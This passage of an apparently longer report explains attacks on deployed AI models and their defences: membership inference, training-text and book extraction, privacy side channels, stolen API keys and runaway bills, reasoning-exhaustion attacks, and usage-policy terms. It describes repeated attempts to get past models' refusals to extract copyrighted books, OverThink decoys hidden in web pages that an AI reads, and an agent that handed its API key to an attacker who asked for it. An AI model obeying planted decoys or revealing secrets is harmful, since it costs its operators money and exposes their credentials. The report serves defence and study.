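The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the record, which is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Training lowers the loss, so the attacker guesses that records with a low loss were in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a model that classifies small photographs, and the guesses were right 60% of the time. But for the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attacker was most confident, they were right only 48% of the time,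 because some photographs are easy to classify even if the model has never seen them.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of privacy risk. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and flips a coin for everyone else is right 50.05% of the time, yet it exposes those few people. Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack catches) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members).

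To allow for easy records, the attacker needs to know what loss to expect on this particular one. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, did this with shadow models trained on similar data. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which Carlini's team developed, trains some shadow models with the record and some without it. It then calculates

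Λ = *p*(loss, if the record was in the training data) / *p*(loss, if it was not)

LiRA assumes that the losses in each group follow a bell curve, so the attacker has to estimate only two averages and two variances. At low false-positive rates, LiRA identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

Suppose that shadow models trained with a patient's record have an average loss of 0.5 on it, and those trained without it have an average of 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the hospital's model has a loss of 0.5 on the record, that is average for the first group and three standard deviations below average for the second. This loss is therefore about 90 times (*e*^4.5) as likely if the hospital trained its model on the record.

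A positive result multiplies the odds that the hospital trained on a person's record by 90, but the resulting probability depends on what the attacker already knew. If the attacker thought the chances were even, the probability rises to 99%. If the attacker knows only that the person lives in a city where the hospital trained on one in every 1,000 residents, it rises from 0.1% to 8.3%. The test is therefore much more revealing to someone who already has a suspicion, such as an employer who knows which hospital an employee goes to.

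### Six thousand queries or one

LiRA needs a lot of computing, but nearly all of it happens on the attacker's own machines. The hospital's server may receive only one query, to get the loss. The hospital can return only the final label instead of probabilities, as some providers do to hinder copying.

This makes the attack harder without preventing it. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues start from a very simple method in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020). The attacker assumes that the model's mistakes are on records it has never seen, and that everything it gets right was in the training data. The accuracy of these guesses is

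1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data)/2

An attacker can guess that a record was in the training data if the model labels it correctly, and that it wasn't if the model gets it wrong. If the model scores 100% on its training data and 92% on new data, these guesses are right 54% of the time on an even mix of the two. To do better, the attacker sends altered versions of the record and measures how much alteration it takes to change the label. Models tend to keep the correct label through larger alterations if they trained on the record.

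*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these attacks on an image classifier. The table shows the highest precision each attack reached while finding more than 1% of all members. Precision is the share of images the attack labelled as members that really were members.

| Label-only attack | Queries per image | Best precision |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the smallest change that alters the label (two versions) | About 6,000 | 64.5% and 71.4% |
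| Adding random noise | About 700 | 61.3% |
| Making routine alterations | About 10 | 69.2% |
| OSLO | 1 | 96.2% |

OSLO avoids the search by preparing a modified image before querying the target model. The attacker trains substitute models on similar images and uses them to alter the image being tested just enough to fool a model that wasn't trained on it. If the target model still classifies the image correctly, it was probably trained on the original. The attacker needs suitable data to train the substitutes, and the results are for small image classifiers, so OSLO may not work as well elsewhere.

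With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, the 6,000-query attacks would take one account six days. They also send thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, a pattern that detectors like PRADA look for. OSLO would use only one of the day's 1,000 requests, and the provider would see a single, slightly distorted photograph. Even a limit of ten requests a day, which few honest customers could accept, would allow ten OSLO tests a day.

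Authentication can protect training data better if the model has only a few legitimate users. If a hospital lets only its own 50 clinicians query a model, an outsider can't send a request without stealing a login. The operator of a public chatbot can't exclude strangers this way.

### How well do these tests work on language models?

Attacks that rely on shadow models are hard to carry out against a large language model because training even one shadow model is so expensive. Researchers therefore tried attacks that need none. Duan, Suri and colleagues found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that these attacks often barely beat random guessing in controlled tests.

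The attacks might have been too weak, or language models might be inherently hard to test. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per attack. LiRA clearly beat guessing, which scores an AUC of 0.5. But when models saw each training example once, as is common in large training runs, its AUC was only between 0.547 and 0.699, with no steady trend as the models got larger.

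Repetition made a bigger difference. The AUC was 0.620 when a model with 44 million parameters trained once on a full dataset, and 0.744 when it trained twice on half the dataset. A company that fine-tunes a model repeatedly on a small set of customer records may therefore expose those customers more than the results for ordinary training suggest.

To repeat this experiment on a frontier model, an attacker would have to train dozens of comparable models, which hardly anyone could afford. At present, that cost probably protects people in the training data more than any limit on queries does.

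*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a newer attack that avoids the cost by estimating probabilities from output text alone. The attack samples a model's next word several times at every point in a passage and counts how often the sampled word matches the real one or comes close in meaning. It repeats this with known training texts placed before the passage, and again with texts the model couldn't have seen. The added texts tend to change the probabilities by different amounts for passages that were in the training data and passages that weren't, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

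At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attack identified 67.3% of members for GPT-5-Chat, 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, an average of 42%. The attack is much less useful when members are rare. If 1% of the passages an attacker tests were in the training data, only about 8% of the positive results will be correct at that average rate.

The 42% may also be too high, because the test's members and non-members come from different periods. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) took the members from Wikipedia material on events added in 2015 and 2016, and the non-members from events added between March and September 2025. A model predicts text about recent events poorly because its training data doesn't cover them, so a high score may partly reflect the age of the topic. For this reason, Hayes and colleagues criticise earlier tests that split the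 data by date. Someone checking whether a private email was in the training data would need to distinguish it from other emails of the same period, which is probably much harder.

Query limits would slow this attack somewhat. Testing a 32-word passage takes up to 960 requests (32 words × 10 samples × 3 settings). A limit of 1,000 requests a day would hold one account to a single passage a day, and a limit of 100 would stretch the test to ten days. The requests also closely resemble one another, so monitoring could probably detect them. But an author might use the same method to find out whether a company trained on their work, and blocking it would also protect the company from scrutiny.

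### Guessing a missing fact

A neighbour needs only two queries to an insurer's pricing model to find out whether you smoke, and no practical query limit would prevent that. But the neighbour might have guessed correctly without the model, in which case the queries revealed little.

Jayaraman and Evans examined this possibility in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022). Imputation means predicting a missing fact from a person's other details and general patterns in the population, without querying the target model. On census and Texas hospital data, imputation did better than three existing attacks and about as well as a fourth. They concluded that, in these tests, attackers who could only query the model posed no significant privacy risk beyond imputation. They also studied attackers who can inspect the model's internals, which may reveal more, so keeping the weights private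 still makes sense.

For example, suppose 80% of people with your age, job and income don't smoke. Anyone who guesses that you don't smoke has an 80% chance of being right, so an attack that is right 82% of the time adds only two percentage points. Even those two points may have nothing to do with your record. If the attack does equally well against a version of the model trained without your record, the model has learned something about smokers in general, and leaving your record out wouldn't have protected you. You might still object to an insurer offering such accurate guesses to your neighbours, but you would be objecting to the model's purpose more than to its handling of your data.

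Model inversion, the attempt to rebuild training data from a model's outputs, tends to reveal the general features of a class. Inverting a model that recognises tumours might produce a picture of a typical tumour, which identifies nobody. But in face recognition each class is one person, so the typical picture is a recognisable face.

Model inversion can take enough queries for a monitor to notice. But an attacker can copy the model first and reconstruct faces from the training data using the copy, as Tramèr and colleagues did, so a provider has to detect the copying early to protect those faces.

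### Recovering whole passages

Large language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training text from the model behind ChatGPT for $200. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

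The researchers counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched text in a nine-terabyte collection from the web, so everything they confirmed was already online. The model may also have produced private text that matched nothing in the collection, but an attacker would have had trouble telling it from text the model had made up. The attack relied on a weakness specific to that model, which the researchers reported to OpenAI three months before publishing.

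Harvesting text this way does take many queries, because the attacker doesn't know in advance what will come out. Nasr and colleagues estimated that the model had memorised at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, and perhaps hundreds of millions. If the price stayed at two cents a passage, extracting a million passages would cost $20,000 and give the provider many chances to notice.

Recovering one particular book can take far fewer requests. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. These are their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

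| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts to get past refusals | Requests for more text | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by risk. The table also shows an unusually successful case. The team mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of which, the Harry Potter novel and *1984*, are still in copyright in the US. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published after the models' training ended, and no model could continue even its opening.

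With a limit of 1,000 requests a day, one account could have finished each of the Claude, Gemini and Grok extractions within a day. Refusals did more to protect the book. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, after about 3,200 recovered words. But a refusal doesn't remove the text from the model, and GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled an identical one.

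Few readers would spend $120 on an imperfect copy of a novel they could buy in a shop. The results matter more to authors as evidence, because judges in two US copyright cases had noted that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

Customers may also be able to weaken a model's refusals if the provider lets them fine-tune it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning made GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduce text from copyrighted books word for word, including books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The tests covered 81 books by 47 authors. A provider can control this risk through authorisation, by deciding which accounts may fine-tune a model and checking what they train it on.

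Protection against membership tests doesn't imply protection against recitation, so a provider has to test for both. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract an example and how easily they could tell that it was in the training data.

### Limiting what one record can change

The developer can do more to protect individual records before the model goes online. Membership tests exploit the difference between a model's behaviour on training data and on new data, so reducing that difference should help. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success was strongly related to the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. A developer can calculate this ratio without running an attack. If the loss is 0.30 on new data and 0.10 on training data, the ratio is 3, and a ratio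 closer to 1 would be safer. But the ratio is an average, so it can be close to 1 even if a few unusual records remain exposed.

Differential privacy gives a guarantee for every record. A training method has this property if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any outcome only slightly. For every set of possible outcomes *S*,

P(*S* with the record) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*S* without the record) + δ

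and the same holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. The usual way to achieve this is to cap each example's influence on every training step and add random noise, which generally makes the model somewhat less accurate.

The definition also limits membership inference. An attacker's verdict of "member" is itself an outcome. Its probability is the true-positive rate if the record was in the training data and the false-positive rate if it wasn't, so

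true-positive rate ≤ *e*^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker can identify at most 0.27% of the records in the training data. The limit rises to 2% at ε = 3 and 15% at ε = 5. At ε = 7, the attacker could in principle identify almost all of them. Readers can therefore learn very little from a provider's claim of differential privacy unless the provider states ε.

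When δ is 0, the likelihood ratio can't exceed *e*^ε either. In the hospital example, the ratio of 90 would fall to at most 2.7 at ε = 1. An attacker who started with even odds could then reach a probability of at most 73%, instead of 99%. This limit holds however many queries the attacker sends or accounts they use, and would hold even if someone stole the weights, because the protection is in the model itself.

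Differential privacy doesn't prevent the neighbour's guess about smoking if the insurer's model learned the pattern from thousands of other customers. It also protects a record much less when the record appears several times. With *k* copies, *e*^ε becomes *e*^(*k*ε), so at ε = 1, ten copies raise the factor from 2.7 to about 22,000. A famous novel reproduced on thousands of websites gets practically no protection unless the developer removes the duplicates first.

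*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that removing duplicates can undermine the privacy guarantee. Before the developer cleans the training data, the attacker adds 256 pictures that each resemble the target picture but don't closely resemble one another. The cleaning software removes these pictures as duplicates if the target is in the dataset and keeps them if it isn't. The target's presence therefore affects 256 other records, but the privacy calculation is based on the assumption that a record affects only itself.

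In tests, training runs with a nominal ε of 1, 1.5 and 3 had a true ε of at least 7.5, 17 and 22 respectively. Even 7.5 is too high to give useful protection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because models memorise repeated data much more readily. The developer has to include this removal in the privacy calculation, which is difficult.

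### Filters and monitors that leak

Some providers check a model's output against its training data and block exact matches. This protects authors whose work the model might otherwise reproduce, but it also gives an attacker a way to search the training data. If the filter lets a passage through, that passage wasn't in the data it checks. If the model repeatedly fails to produce a passage that it should produce easily, the filter has probably matched the passage to the training data.

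Debenedetti and colleagues used this effect on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to work out that its training data ended in about October 2021. They also simulated a more harmful case by giving a filter 1,000 private keys, the secret strings that people use to log in to servers. The language model behind the filter had never trained on these keys, but the team still recovered about 90% of them by guessing each key piece by piece and using the filter's behaviour to confirm correct guesses. Differential privacy in training wouldn't have helped, because the filter uses the data directly.

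Each key took roughly 340,000 queries. At 1,000 a day, one account would need most of a year, so a rate limit would offer real protection against a single user. But an attacker with 340 accounts could finish in a day, and accounts are often cheap. It would be safer to filter only against published works, because confirming that one was in the training data seldom exposes anyone's secrets.

Extra accounts defeat any privacy limit that applies to each user separately. Suppose a hospital allows each account 50 queries about records resembling any one patient's. Someone with 20 accounts can send 1,000 queries and combine the answers. If the hospital adds fresh random noise to every answer, averaging 100 answers to the same question reduces the noise to a tenth.

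The hospital could count similar queries across all its accounts, but then one customer's queries would affect how another's are handled. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a published defence against people who send many variations of one picture to fool a classifier. It stores a fingerprint of every image users send and rejects new images that closely match an earlier one. The team submitted 1,000 images that simulated users had already sent and 1,000 that they hadn't. The defence rejected all of the first group and none of the second, so a single upload revealed whether somebody else had sent a picture. If a medical service used this defence, a stranger with a copy of someone's scan could check whether a clinic had submitted it.

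This leak exposes customers' queries rather than training data, and it could also affect monitors that detect copying. When Debenedetti's team wrote, no monitor of that kind combined queries across accounts, but they warned that PRADA would leak in a similar way if it did. The later monitors by Khilar and by Liu and colleagues do combine them, but probably reveal much less about any one query because they respond to shifts across hundreds of queries rather than a single match. A provider can reduce the risk further by randomising how many similar queries trigger a response, as Debenedetti's team suggests, or by delaying its response, so that the sender can't tell which query caused it.

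## How do they limit stolen access and runaway bills?

Stolen computing, unlike a membership test, usually shows up in somebody's bill. There are four ways to run up someone else's bill. A stranger may find a model server that doesn't require a key, or use a stolen key. An account holder may share or resell access against the provider's terms. Someone may also send requests that take far more computing than they appear to need. Authentication helps only with the open server, because the other requests carry valid credentials.

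### Servers that ask for no key

Ollama is free software for running language models on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from that computer, but the owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. Anyone who finds the server can then use it, while the owner pays for the electricity and hardware.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted a cumulative 175,108 of these servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while about 23,000 kept reappearing and produced most of the activity. The total may include some machines more than once, because many were on telecom networks, including home connections, where addresses often change.

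Other counts are much smaller. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found over 25,000 servers in April 2026 with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The security group Cisco Talos had found only 1,139 with Shodan in September 2025, before Shodan became better at recognising Ollama. Also in September 2025, Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 10,600 public servers and sent each two harmless questions. About 1,500 answered at least one, so the number of usable servers may be far lower than the headline counts.

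Requiring a credential would solve most of this problem. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends putting firewalls and gateways in front of APIs, partly for this purpose. But nobody can require them, because the developer of a downloadable model can't see who runs it. The owners also risk more than a higher electricity bill, because almost half of the servers that SentinelLABS found advertised tool calling, which lets a model operate other software.

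An open server can also expose a key to a paid service. In March 2026, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was running AI agents through a web app on a personal cloud server. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but a fault silently disabled the login. According to METR (2026), an attacker found the app, got the API key by asking one of the agents for it, and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free.

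### A stolen key passes the check

Authentication can't distinguish a copied key from the original. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the defendants, a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139, built a tool for generating images and a relay that attached stolen customer keys to its users' requests. Microsoft's servers accepted the requests, and the group made thousands of harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities.

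Microsoft discovered the scheme in July 2024 because someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. An investigation then showed that the keys were stolen. Content monitoring therefore caught misuse that authentication had missed, but it can miss thieves who generate only permitted content, as three of the unnamed defendants apparently did.

Microsoft sued in Virginia in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, but the complaint says that exactly how it obtained all the keys is unknown. These are Microsoft's allegations. Its *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says the seizure cut off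 the group's revenue but mentions no final judgment.

### What thefts have cost

The security company Sysdig dates the practice, known as LLMjacking, to May 2024. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* estimated that a victim could lose over $100,000 a day if the thief used the most expensive models. Sysdig sells protection against such thefts, and its figure was a potential cost, but actual bills have since reached that level. Google's security researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in 2026, and up to $1 million before the victim cut off access.

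Small customers can lose a great deal too. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month with Google. In February 2026, someone used their key to run up $82,314 in charges over two days.

Some victims had published the key themselves, when this was fairly safe. Websites that show a Google map often include a key in the page, because each visitor's browser has to send it. The forum post *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* describes a key like this, which the person who runs a Brazilian family tyre shop's website created in 2021 without restricting it to Maps. In late 2025 they switched on Google's Gemini models for a small internal app, and the old key could then call Gemini as well. On 10 June 2026 Google charged their card $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500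 pending. The shop's usual bill was $44 a month. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* reports the same problem with another customer's Maps key from 2018. Both posts give only the victim's side.

Other thieves break into companies that store many customers' keys. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that an attack on the coding tool OpenCode on 16 October left users with charges of hundreds of dollars to over $1,000 each. Four days later an intruder got into Railway, which hosts other people's software. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues' *Incident Report* (2026) says Railway's staff noticed after six and a half hours, but the intruder went on to decrypt stored settings from up to 100,000 customer workspaces. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* adds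 that the intruder searched for settings whose names suggested AI keys. Railway put the unauthorised use at $740,000.

Victims may not get their money back. After the Railway theft, Amazon and Google began issuing refunds, OpenAI considered claims case by case, and the aggregator OpenRouter refused refunds under its terms. Railway promised to cover whatever the providers didn't. The Mexican developers had no such guarantee, and Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that Google had not offered to reduce their bill. The customer with the 2018 key was still waiting for a decision after two months.

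### Making a stolen key less useful

The cost of a stolen key is roughly the thief's rate of spending multiplied by the time before someone disables the key. A provider or customer can reduce either, or block the key from being used for expensive computing at all.

Scoped credentials do the last of these. When the owner creates a key, they restrict its use, for example to one service, certain models or requests from certain network addresses. If the tyre shop had limited its key to Maps, a thief's request to Gemini would have passed authentication but failed authorisation, and the shop would have paid nothing for it.

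Every system that accepts the credential has to enforce its limits. The Railway intruder first took a credential meant only for tasks such as uploading packaged software, but an internal system accepted it as proof of a trusted client. Scoping also gives less protection when a key is meant for calling a model. The travel firm could restrict its key to one cheap model and to requests from its own server. That would block a thief elsewhere, but not one who had broken into the server.

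Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use stolen access. The firm's server proves its identity to the cloud platform and receives an access token that works for perhaps an hour, so it doesn't need to store a permanent key. The server requests a new token before the old one expires, and any stolen copy of the old token stops working at expiry. Azure OpenAI accepts both permanent keys and access tokens from Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft advises customers to use the identity service for live systems, although keys are the default on most Azure services.

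A thief who still controls the server can request another access token, and a thief with enough control over the cloud account can create new credentials. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that some intruders created their own accounts to keep their access, and disguised one as a tool for reducing bills. The victim then has to find and remove these accounts as well as cancel the stolen credential.

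Secret scanning searches code for strings that look like API keys, to find exposed keys before thieves do. Keys are easier to spot if the provider starts every one with the same few characters. A scan run before the developer publishes the code can block publication. If the code is already public, the site hosting it can alert the provider, which checks whether the key is live and cancels it or warns the owner. Thieves run the same searches, so a scan even a day after publication may be too late.

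Scanning the source code may also miss keys that end up in a finished website. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a developer traces a theft to a key in the code that visitors' browsers download. Scanning public code would not have helped Railway's customers either, since their keys were in encrypted private storage.

### A bucket of 100,000 tokens

Rate limits slow a thief's spending, but limiting the number of requests does this poorly because calls can differ greatly in cost. Help Net Security reports that one thief made just over 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million, or about $2 a call. iTnews reports that thieves used two other stolen keys for about 2.5 million calls, which probably cost over $100,000, or at least four cents each. The first theft cost far more but involved only about a fifth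 as many calls, so counting calls would have made it look less serious.

Providers therefore often limit tokens as well, and a common method is the token bucket. For example, a bucket might hold up to 100,000 tokens and refill at 1,000 a second. Each request takes out as many tokens as it uses, and if there aren't enough left, the provider refuses the request or makes it wait. The bucket stops refilling once it is full, so an account can't save up unused tokens from a quiet week for one enormous burst.

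The provider doesn't know in advance how long an answer will be, so it can reserve the maximum number of tokens and return those the model doesn't use. For example, a request with 200 tokens of input and a maximum answer of 4,000 first takes 4,200 tokens from the bucket. If the answer is 300 tokens long, the provider puts 3,700 back.

If the travel firm's 1,000 daily requests use 1,000 tokens each, and all tokens cost $10 per million, the firm spends $10 a day. If all 1,000 reviews arrive at once, the full bucket covers the first 100, and the refills cover the other 900 over the next 15 minutes.

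A thief who starts with a full bucket and uses every refill can draw

100,000 + (1,000 × 86,400) = 86.5 million tokens

in a day, since a day has 86,400 seconds. That costs $865. The bucket has limited the damage, but the thief can still spend over 86 times as much as the firm.

A slower refill would limit the thief but also delay the firm's own work. At 20 tokens a second, the thief could draw only about 1.8 million tokens a day, worth $18. But if all the reviews arrived at once, the firm would need twelve and a half hours to process them. Because the limit has to allow for the firm's busiest moments, a thief can use tokens at that peak rate all day.

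Large companies can lose so much because they need much higher limits. At $10 per million tokens, losing nearly $1 million in eight hours means using around 3.5 million tokens a second, 3,500 times the refill rate in this example.

The limit also has to cover all the usage a customer pays for. If each key has its own limit, a thief who can create ten keys can use ten times as much. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's account of an attacker who got round rate limits by continually creating and deleting service accounts (the identities that software uses to log in) inside the victim's cloud. A limit on the whole organisation would have counted those accounts' usage together.

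### Stopping at $50

A hard spending cap limits the total loss directly. The provider keeps a running total of the day's charges and refuses requests once it reaches the cap. Here is what the thief in the example could take in one day if the bucket is combined with other controls:

| Controls on the stolen credential | Tokens the thief can draw | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token bucket only | 86.5 million | $865 |
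| Bucket, and someone cancels the key after three hours | 10.9 million | $109 |
| Bucket and a $50 daily cap | 5 million | $50 |
| Bucket and an access token that expires after an hour | 3.7 million | $37 |

The last row assumes that the thief can't get another access token. The cap works even if the thief can, and even if nobody notices the theft.

However, the cap applies to the firm as well as the thief. If the thief starts at midnight, the $50 runs out in about 82 minutes, and the firm's review summaries then stop for more than 22 hours. Someone who wanted to take the service offline would only have to steal the key and spend $50 of the firm's money. A rush of real customers could also use up the cap and stop the service. A hospital or an emergency service might reasonably prefer a large bill to an outage.

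Separate caps make this less disruptive. The firm could use one key for its reviews, capped at $30 a day, and another for its chatbot, capped at $20. If someone stole the chatbot's key, the reviews would continue. The provider could also slow requests as spending approaches the cap, which would give staff more time to respond.

A cap works only as quickly as the provider adds up the charges. The tyre shop's first $7,500 in charges built up at about $125 a minute. At that rate, a $50 cap could let through up to $1,250 if the provider updated the total every ten minutes. A thief with administrative control of a cloud account may also be able to raise the cap, so the firm should keep permission to change it on a separate credential from the one its software uses every day.

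Some customers can't cap their spending. METR says it could not set a spending limit on keys like the one it lost, and because the credits were free, no payment would have failed.

### Noticing in time

Alerts don't interrupt the service, but they rely on somebody responding. Suppose the travel firm's provider sends an alert when a day's spending reaches $30, three times the usual amount. A thief who starts at midnight triggers it after about 48 minutes. If the staff see the alert and cancel the key eight hours later, the thief will have spent $318.

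A small, steady customer is easy to protect in this way. The Mexican developers normally spent about $6 a day, so almost any sensible threshold would have flagged spending of $41,000 in a day. An organisation whose usage varies widely is harder to protect. METR often runs huge evaluations, so its staff were used to heavy token use and spurious error messages. Not everyone could see rate-limited requests on its dashboard. METR has since added spending alerts where it can and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

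Thieves can also keep their early activity below the alert threshold. Help Net Security reports that one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. A better alert would also check where requests come from and which models they use. If a key has only been used from one server to summarise reviews, a request from another country to generate images looks suspicious, even if it costs only a few cents.

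The provider can act automatically instead of waiting for the customer. The developer whose key was in the website's code says that Google suspended the project soon after the spike. The project had been idle for five months, so the change in usage was very clear, but the thief spent about $6,000 in 40 minutes. Suspension probably kept the loss well below that of the Mexican developers, but a much lower cap on an idle project would have reduced it further.

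### When the account holder agrees

Customers who share or resell their own access won't report a theft, though they are usually breaking the provider's terms. Under Microsoft's customer agreement, for example, customers may not "distribute, sublicense, rent, lease, or lend" its products. If the customer pays for each token, the provider is still paid for the extra use. With a flat monthly fee, extra use raises the provider's costs but not its revenue.

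A provider can limit the loss from shared subscriptions by capping usage, without identifying who is sharing. If a $200 subscription includes at most $500 worth of computing, ten people sharing it can't use more than $500 worth between them, an average of $50 each. The provider can also look for signs of sharing, such as simultaneous use from distant places, but one person with several devices and a VPN can produce the same pattern.

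It isn't always clear whether a reseller's access is shared or stolen. Jet Night, an underground service, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited access to models that would cost $100 to $250 through a comparable legitimate subscription. Google's researchers think the service can profit only by using stolen keys. They also found a fake portal for joining a group of AI users. It tricked people looking for shared access into pasting in data that contained a live access token, which let the attackers in without a password or a second login check.

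### Small requests that need a lot of computing

A request can also be expensive because of what it makes the model do. Shumailov and colleagues (2021) designed inputs called sponge examples, which increased the energy that language and vision models used by 10 to 200 times. One way to do this with text is to use unusual strings of characters, which may take many tokens where a common word of the same length takes one or two. A limit on the number of characters therefore may not prevent the extra work.

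Attackers can drive up token use far more on reasoning models, because the model determines how long it works on a problem before answering. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys several attacks that exploit this. ReasoningBomb produced an average of 18,759 tokens per request, six to seven times as many as ordinary queries. ThinkTrap used 50 to 100 times as many tokens as standard requests. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) altered the logic of maths problems so that models kept searching for an answer, which lengthened the output by up to 26.1 times. Its inputs, developed on a small model, also worked on large commercial ones. Some of these figures are averages and others are best cases, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

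An attacker who pays by the token bears the cost of the attack, which is about 19 cents for an average ReasoningBomb request at $10 per million tokens. The attack therefore makes more sense with a stolen key or a flat-fee subscription. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) assumes an attacker with ordinary subscriptions, whose requests follow the content rules and stay within the rate limits. Suppose a $20 monthly plan allows 100 requests a day. A subscriber who made that many ordinary requests, at about 2,900 tokens each, would use roughly $87 worth of tokens a month at list prices. An attacker would use about $563 worth with the same number of requests. An allowance measured in tokens would close this gap, though honest subscribers with hard questions would run out sooner.

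The attacker may not need an account. *OverThink* (2025) describes hiding decoy problems in web pages or other material that a model will read while working for someone else. The model spends tokens on the decoy but still answers the original question correctly, so the user has little reason to suspect anything. According to the survey, generic decoys increased the amount of reasoning by up to 46 times, and decoys tailored to the surrounding material increased it by up to 7.8 times.

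The travel firm would be an easy target because its software reads reviews written by strangers. Suppose that half of the 1,000 tokens in each request are reasoning. A decoy that multiplied the reasoning by 46 would add 22,500 tokens, or about 23 cents. If 200 of a day's 1,000 reviews contained decoys, the firm's bill would rise from $10 to $55, exceeding the $50 cap. Someone with no key could therefore take the service offline by posting reviews.

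The best protection here is probably a token limit on each request. If the firm stopped the model after 2,000 tokens, the 200 decoys would add at most $2 to the day's bill. But the model might reach the limit before writing the summary, and the firm would have to retry or leave those reviews without one. The limit is much easier to choose for hotel reviews, which all need about the same amount of work, than for a general chatbot, where a legitimate maths question may need 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

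## What force does a usage policy have in law?

A provider that has identified a copier can also go to court. Its claim would usually start from the usage policy, which becomes part of a contract when a customer opens an account. The wording changes from time to time, but in 2025 the three main American providers had similar terms:

| Provider | Competing models | Automated collection | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
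| OpenAI | Customers may not use output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI" | Individual users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | Supported countries only |
| Anthropic | Businesses may not "train competing AI models" | Individual users need an API key or Anthropic's permission | Supported regions only, with a further ban based on ownership |
| Google | Developers may not "develop models that compete with the Services" | Users may not ignore machine-readable instructions on Google's pages | Available regions only |

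The ban on competing models matters most here. APIs are designed to let programs collect answers, so the rules on automated collection apply mainly to chat websites. But the word "compete" is vague. The travel firm would hardly be competing with OpenAI if it used OpenAI's answers to train a small model that sorts its own reviews, but it might be if it sold that model to other firms.

### Breach of contract

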